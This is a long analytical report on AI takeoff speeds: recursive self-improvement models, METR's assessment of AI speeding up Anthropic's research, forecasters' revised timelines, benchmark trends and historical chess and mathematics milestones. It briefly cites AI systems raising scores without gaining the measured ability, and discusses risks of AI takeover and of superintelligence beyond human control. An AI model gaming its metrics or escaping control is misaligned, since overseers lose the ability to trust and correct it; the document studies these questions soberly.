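Few people would experience it that way, because developers release new systems only every few months. A company that released one system in month 18 and another in month 20 would improve its software 26-fold between them. At the original pace of one doubling every six months, that is about 2.4 years of progress in two months. By AI Impacts' method, this would be a jump of a little over two years if the forecaster extended the original trend, and no jump if they used the accelerating curve. Outsiders might be even more surprised if the company used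 its best systems for research without releasing them.

Progress could also speed up abruptly when AI takes over the research, before the feedback has had time to work. Eth and Davidson argue that a company could soon afterwards run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If AI had contributed little until then, progress would suddenly become much faster. Christiano's reply is strongest here, since AI that already did much of the work would have brought part of that speed-up earlier. But if people still had to do even a small part of the research at human speed, they would slow the whole process, so automating that last part might still bring a sharp increase.

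### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If effort doubled every year while software doubled 1.4 times a year, r would be 1.4. Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort grew, which would put r above 1.

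Davidson has also given a more detailed estimate of his own. He starts with a figure of about 1.4 that Epoch AI obtained for programs that recognise images, then adjusts it five times:

- **Up to 2.8**, because more efficient training can produce more capable AI as well as cheaper AI.
- **Up to 4**, because developers also improve models after the main training.
- **Down to 3**, because the computing power for experiments would no longer be growing.
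- **Down to 1.7**, because researchers could no longer find easy gains by trying ideas on ever larger amounts of hardware.
- **Down to 1.2**, because improvements should get harder to find as software approaches its limits.

Davidson gives a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 around this central figure. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long. He spreads the probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which gives r about a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

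That is not much better than even odds, and several of the adjustments are rough judgements large enough to move the answer from one side of 1 to the other. The historical data also make it hard to tell how much researchers and computing power for experiments each contributed, because both grew together. If the added computing power produced most of the gains, AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than the estimates suggest.

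*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which includes gains from more computing power. In AI Impacts' terms, these outcomes are jumps of at least two and nine years, because up to a year of the progress would have happened anyway. So even the larger jump may fall just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, although it would still transform the field within months.

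### Chips, experiments and training time

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Suppose software progress depends equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments, so that its speed is proportional to

√(labour × computing power).

A hundred times as much labour on the same chips would then make progress only ten times as fast. If every idea needed a fixed amount of testing and the chips were already fully occupied, more labour would not speed up progress. Better researchers could partly overcome this limit by choosing experiments more carefully.

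Eth and Davidson reply that software improvements have repeatedly reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. This works best if small experiments predict full-scale results, but small experiments would have understated the benefit of the Transformer.

Training also takes time. Suppose that each doubling of software requires a new model that takes three months to train. When r is 2, the third doubling takes only three months, so from then on training would keep each doubling at three months. Software would still improve 16-fold a year, but progress would stop accelerating.

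Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method cuts the computation needed to train a model to a tenth, they can train that model in about a tenth of the time or train a better one in the same time, but they can't get the full benefit of both. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, don't require a new model.

Eth and Davidson conclude that these obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion but might not prevent it. The model also leaves out growth in computing power, which would probably continue during the explosion and speed it up.

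### Inside Anthropic

AI that is mediocre at self-improvement already exists. The most detailed evidence on how much it contributes is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic develops the Claude models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work, but METR took no payment.

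METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own capabilities index, a single score that combines many AI tests. It compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
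| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and goals, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

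METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers saw early signs that this might soon change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

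Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind its main conclusions. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence METR could publish depends on test scores, which are becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score.

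The acceleration is also hard to see from the public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that their results could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

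METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra (2026) uses a three-part calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to argue that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

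The first concerns software's share of progress. Effective compute grows through better software and more computing power, and only software has sped up. If each had supplied half of past growth, software would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

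She then assumes that software progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. The square-root formula therefore requires labour to be 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²) as productive.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster to maintain the new pace. This raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold, as if every researcher could do ten days' work in one, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's employees informally estimate the speed-up at about 12-fold, but people are not reliable judges of their own productivity.

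A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with much more than writing code. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as productive, a similar formula would give an overall speed-up of only √8, or about 2.8.

Under the same assumptions, for Anthropic's progress to double again, to four times its original pace, software would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it originally did. Labour would then have to be about 30 to 49 times as productive, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. This could happen soon if AI's contribution keeps growing as fast as it has in the past year. But the calculation implies that a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace, so AI's usefulness to researchers must grow very quickly for progress to keep accelerating.

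Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks METR's findings strongly suggest that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderately support the idea that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces still more capable AI. METR observed the loop while people were still doing much of the work and the supply of chips was growing. It could not directly observe what would happen with full automation and a fixed supply of chips, the conditions to which r applies.

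### New forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little. Their preferred method tracked how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up, so AI that makes programmers 1.5 times as fast counts as halfway to making them twice as fast. They then estimated how quickly the resulting number was doubling and extended the trend until AI could replace the programmers.

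METR's assessment changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated in November that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of them, previously gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

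This is a large revision to base on one assessment of one company, especially when outsiders can't see most of the evidence. The revision also mainly concerns when AI will automate research, which doesn't determine how much faster progress will become afterwards.

Christiano's forecast has also changed a lot. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In a November 2026 interview, also titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence, he meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

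Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, another country could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and the developers would find it very hard to stop even if they saw their systems going wrong. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI, but he spoke as a private citizen.

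The leading gradualist of the earlier debate therefore now takes seriously a takeoff lasting about a year. This is consistent with his view that mediocre AI would come first, since AI had been speeding up research for some time before he revised his forecast. But it casts doubt on his prediction that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, the economy would not have completed a four-year doubling beforehand, so the prediction could come true only if factories, laboratories and other physical industries took years to catch up.

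### The case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong even to sustain itself.

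In a simplified model of this claim, each gain in AI leads to a further gain k times as large, as in a chain reaction. Naam's estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2 at present. When k is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the original, so this feedback would increase each gain made by people by only 11% to 25%. Progress would still depend on what people and new chips contributed.

Naam's main reason is that progress gets harder. AI developers have kept up their pace by spending exponentially more on research, so they may need better AI to avoid slowing down. For example, if steady progress requires research effort to double every year, AI that doubles research effort every year won't speed progress up. Cotra's calculation includes the same effect, which is why her estimate of the labour speed-up rises over time.

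He also argues that impressive figures about AI translate into smaller gains in useful results. An AI might write many times as much code as a person without making research many times as fast, because researchers also have to decide what to try, run experiments and understand what happened. Real research is messier than the tests on which AI does well, so a trend in test scores may suggest that AI will be able to do the whole job sooner than it actually will.

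In his September essay, Naam saw no sign of acceleration, but METR found one six weeks later using data he didn't have. In the simplified picture, AI that makes progress 1.7 times as fast corresponds to a feedback strength of about 0.41. That is two to four times Naam's estimate, but the feedback would still have to become about two and a half times as strong to sustain itself.

Naam's argument about diminishing returns holds up better, because one year of faster progress can't show how quickly good ideas will run out. METR's lowest figure, 1.1, would also fit his estimate of the feedback. He admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

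### Whether AI can tell when it has improved

Other sceptics doubt that AI can do the research at all. In 2025 Patel thought AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back for years, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he replies to readers who disagree.

One reader who uses AI at work every day sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. He argues that to start an intelligence explosion, AI only has to be good at AI research, which would then produce AI that is better at everything else. He imagines as much progress in a single year as in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. By AI Impacts' method, that would be a jump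 of about five years.

Another reader, Cindy Wu, objects that AI can optimize for a metric only after someone has defined a good one. Intelligence is hard to define, and AI systems often find ways to raise their scores without gaining the ability the metric was supposed to measure. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague ideas about ability into tasks and data that AI can't exploit.

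Patel answers that AI research has many results that a computer can check. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text outside its training data, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how soon it works out general relativity. Methods that improve one such result often help with other tasks. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, for instance, and it also works well for writing and generating images.

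Patel also replies to the point about data. In his study with Han, most of the gains from better data came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers did this work without expert knowledge of other fields, so he thinks AI systems could do it too.

This makes it plausible that AI could automate much of AI research, but it doesn't answer Naam's objection that the feedback is too weak. A computer can check whether a model predicts text better, but each gain may still take more work than the last. The examples also favour abilities that are easy to score, whereas testing whether an AI can run a laboratory for a year takes a year, however fast the AI thinks.

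Forecasters who know the evidence well still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil how likely one is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough that governments need a plan.

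## Have AI capabilities so far risen smoothly?

On most broad measures, AI progress sped up around 2024 and may have sped up again in 2026. The best-documented candidate for a jump in capabilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was roughly half a year ahead of the company's earlier trend.

### Smooth error, sudden skills

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. They measure its error by how little probability it gave to the text that came next. For years this error fell smoothly as developers used larger networks, more data and more computing power.

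Particular skills often seemed to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of skills that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. For example, the small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

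Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. An answer with one wrong digit earned nothing, so steady improvement on each digit produced an abrupt improvement in whole answers. Steadily rising reliability can suddenly let AI finish long jobs in the same way. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same GPT-3 models improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

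Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the sudden appearances, but not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. For some skills, most copies either learned the skill or failed to, with few in between, and larger models had a better chance of learning it. That chance can rise gradually with size, but a developer who trains only one model of each size will see a jump.

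By late 2026, language models' prediction error was no longer falling at a steady rate. OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This is a change in the rate of improvement, and the data come from one company and one kind of text. But it shows that the rate can change within a year even on the smoothest measure of AI progress.

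### What a smooth curve is worth

People were already disputing the link between prediction error and useful skills in 2021. In an exchange quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for measuring prediction error. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave two reasons why this was less reassuring than it sounded.

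Gwern's first point was that a trend doesn't continue by itself. He described progress as a stack of S-curves, in which each method takes off, improves quickly and levels out. If nobody finds the next method in time, progress stops. GPT-3 mattered because it showed that making models bigger still improved them, when many experts had expected those gains to stop. Alexander accepted this but thought it barely weakened Christiano's position, since progress had still been gradual and predictable.

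Gwern's second reason was that nobody can tell from the curve which point on it matters. A model with an error of 0.95 on the Penn Treebank was a toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.80 was useful, but the reason can't be found in the numbers. Even people at OpenAI who believed in scaling could not have predicted in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters. Extending the trend suggested that AI would reach an error of 0.62 around 2027, but nobody could say how low the error would have to be for AI to invent superweapons.

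Yudkowsky called the gradualists' use of such curves a shell game, and Christiano responded by offering to forecast jobs, revenue and benchmarks as well.

Revenue is a partial test of that answer. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. Anthropic was growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so part of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total.

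So far, Christiano was right that AI would become valuable gradually, though the rise has been very steep. Gwern's second objection still stands, because it concerns thresholds that AI has not yet reached. A forecaster can predict next year's revenue or prediction error fairly well without knowing whether next year's system will be able to do something no earlier system could.

### Testing for a change of speed

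Whether progress has accelerated is easier to test. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability:

- its own capabilities index, which combines dozens of tests
- METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task that AI can complete
- an index of mathematical ability
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Combining tests avoids a problem with single ones. In the model behind the mathematics index, the chance that an AI answers a question correctly is

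P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. An AI whose ability is three units below the difficulty succeeds about 5% of the time, and one that is three units above succeeds about 95% of the time. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score on such a question creeps from 5% to 12% in the first year, then leaps from 27% to 50% in the third. Progress in θ is perfectly steady, so an index that estimates θ won't mistake the leap for an acceleration.

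The eight curves ranged from a single straight line, meaning constant progress, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict the next six months. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. This tests whether a curve can forecast, which is harder than fitting past data.

On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a higher, steeper one for reasoning models. A single line fitted WeirdML best. That test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

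Epoch AI could not establish exactly how progress had accelerated. On individual measures, several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well as the two lines. AI made a small jump in 2024 if progress followed the two lines, but none if it followed one of the curves. Likewise, the SS Great Eastern's jump in size was enormous or negligible depending on the curve. The reasoning models also arrived at about the same time as two other changes, more training by trial and reward and more computing power spent on each answer, so it is unclear from the timing which of the three mattered most.

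### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the alarm it caused was about its skill at hacking. Anthropic's earlier models had improved along a straight line on the company's own capabilities index, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

The size of the gap depends on how one fits the trend. Anthropic fitted one trend up to Opus 4.6 and another from there onwards. The slope rose by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, which implies 8.6 months of progress in two months. But the second trend rests almost entirely on Mythos Preview. When Anthropic started the second trend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the slope rose by a factor of only 1.9. Todd read the company's chart as showing about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of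 13.6 points a year.

AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time that passed, turns these estimates into jumps:

| Estimate | Calculation | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| New trend from Opus 4.6 | 8.6 − 2 months | 6.6 months |
| Distance above the old trend | 5.8 / 13.6 years | 5.1 months |
| Todd's reading of the chart | 6 − 2 months | 4 months |

Even the largest is about one-eighteenth of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

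Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large training run. One model above the trend line could be a fluke, and Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a network about five times as large. If Anthropic got the gain by making a much bigger model than usual, the progress came earlier than it otherwise would have, and Anthropic could not keep increasing the size at that rate. Todd also considers two explanations under which the fast progress would continue. AI might have learned general planning and error-correction skills that help with tasks of any length, or it might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. He doubts the second, because he estimates that the speed-up at the time was too small to explain the gain.

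Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, supports the explanation based on size. It belonged to Anthropic's smaller, cheaper line of models and scored only one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. But it came too soon to show whether using Mythos Preview inside the company would improve later models.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted the data that METR published in November, which include models Anthropic had not released. The data fit a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This is a quick reanalysis of a small number of points, but if it is right, the new model brought both a jump equivalent to some months of progress and a lasting increase in the pace, as reasoning models seem to have done in 2024.

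There may have been no jump for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote, but outside analysts converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and put the model on the existing trend. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on that index, so it may have caught up. That could put Anthropic well ahead of its own trend without putting it ahead of the industry's.

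### The index in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new score is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but warn that it is "just one data point".

A rough calculation suggests that Fable 5.2's record score of 174 is only slightly above the earlier trend. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. At that rate, the record would have reached about 172 after another 15 months, in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was less than two months ahead. Two intervals are too few to rule out a recent change of speed, but they do rule out a large jump on this index between mid-2024 and November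 2026.

Differences of a few points are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives only a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Lee broke down Astra's overall score, then 166, by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. So an overall score can rise steadily while the leading system gains in one subject and trails in another.

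A system can also get a record score and still be unable to do a person's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. This is a newer form of Gwern's problem. The index rises smoothly, but nobody knows which score corresponds to a competent researcher.

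### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. An AI's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR pays experts to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has each AI attempt the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

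In METR's original paper on the measure, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, the horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

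In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon could have been almost the same as Opus 4.5's or more than ten times as long.

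The estimate was so vague because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where an AI's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that are too difficult for the AI. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, so the newsletter Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Most of the human times for long tasks were also estimates, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

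METR's time horizon trend has held up better than its individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of the same proportion on short and long tasks moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which would bend the line.

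Multiplying the length of tasks AI can complete by a given amount is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI whose underlying ability rose at a constant rate would seem to improve much faster between 2 and 30 minutes. This could exaggerate progress up to about the end of 2024, but the best models were past 30 minutes by early 2025, so it can't explain why the length of tasks they can complete has kept doubling quickly since then.

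METR published a new version in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, while models lag on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

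Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon also greatly overstates what AI does at work. He compares METR's figure for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with task lengths reported from inside OpenAI and Google. For the newest models, he estimates METR's figure from scores on the capabilities index. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

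Part of this gap comes from the comparison, since Naam extrapolates METR's figures from another index and real tasks differ from METR's in more than length. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that AI does worse when people judge its work as a whole. But these differences make it harder to explain a gap in growth rate than a gap in level. If the gap in growth rate persists, AI's useful work will improve more gradually than its test scores, the reverse of what Christiano's critics feared.

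### Crashing waves or a rising tide

METR's results imply that AI can go from almost always failing at a given task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call such a surge a "crashing wave" and contrast it with a "rising tide", in which AI gradually gets better at many tasks at once. If crashing waves were common across the economy, workers could lose their jobs to AI with little warning.

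METR's fitted curve can be used to estimate how long a wave lasts. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and, by Todd's figures, about one hour at 80%. Those success rates are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so making a task 12 times shorter multiplies the odds of success by four. Going from 10% success to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which on the same curve requires the horizon to double about 11 times. That would take nearly four years at four months per doubling, or more than six years at seven months. Even with a crashing wave, someone measuring success on the task would therefore have several years' warning, though someone who noticed AI only when it became dependable might have none.

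MIT FutureTech examined AI's performance on thousands of real-world work tasks outside software. Its *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reports that AI is improving quickly on these tasks, but more smoothly than METR's data suggested, and that sudden jumps, or crashing waves, are "the exception, not the rule".

The two findings are compatible if software, where computers can check the answers, is unusual. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects AI's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across valuable work. AI would then surge on different tasks at different times, and the average over thousands of tasks would rise smoothly. Task length also predicts success only loosely. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

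The MIT study is good evidence against a sudden change across all office work at the levels AI had reached by early 2026. It is weaker evidence about any one occupation, since the average can rise smoothly even if AI improves suddenly at the few tasks a particular job depends on. It also can't rule out a jump at higher levels of ability.

### Surprise without a jump

AI progress repeatedly shocked many people over the past two years, even though the broad measures show no large jump. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

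Todd's forecasts were better than most but still too slow. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year earlier. His forecasts for mathematics were also years too slow. He did better on METR's time horizon at 80% success. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October that prediction still seemed on course.

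He gives two main reasons for his errors, and neither involves a sudden jump in capabilities. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also misread test scores. When ability rises steadily, a low score tends to multiply rather than rise by a fixed amount, so going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and later expects it to go from 10% to 12% will badly underestimate the next score, even if progress is steady.

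The first mistake can cause large errors in forecasts of time horizons. A time horizon of five hours at the start of a year grows to about 16 hours by the end if it doubles every seven months, and to 40 hours if it doubles every four. A forecaster who settles on 25 hours will be far off whichever trend continues, even though neither trend contains a jump. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, so some of the surprise came from progress speeding up again.

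Progress has been slower than the bolder forecast *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their forecast's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Largely the same progress was faster than most superforecasters had expected.

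## What happened where AI has already passed the best humans?

Computers overtook the best human chess players around 1997 and the best Go players in 2016. In the autumn of 2026, AI overtook the best mathematicians at proving theorems. These fields offer the closest thing to direct evidence about takeoff, because in each one AI has gone from competent to better than anyone alive. But all three fields are narrow, and a computer can check whether AI has succeeded in them.

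| Field | Competent | Beyond the best | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program earns a master's title, 1983 | Deep Blue beats the world champion, 1997 | 14 years |
| Go | Programs match strong amateurs, 2012 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 years |
| Mathematics | Silver-medal standard at the school olympiad, July 2024 | A proof of a famous open problem, about October 2026 | A little over 2 years |

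The starting points are only roughly comparable. Chess masters and strong amateur Go players have studied their game for years, while a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is still far from being a research mathematician. AI therefore had further to go in mathematics than in chess or Go, but it took less time.

### Chess

Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began playing in human tournaments in 1967 and performed like a modest club player. In 1983 Belle became the first program to earn a master's title. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The best human players could still compete with programs for some years. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost to a later version in 2006.

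Ratings make this progress easy to measure. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In chess ratings, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the top program's rating rose from about 1,600 in the mid-1980s to about 2,900 in 2007, a little under 60 points a year. The list shows no obvious break in this trend in the late 1990s, when programs drew level with human champions.

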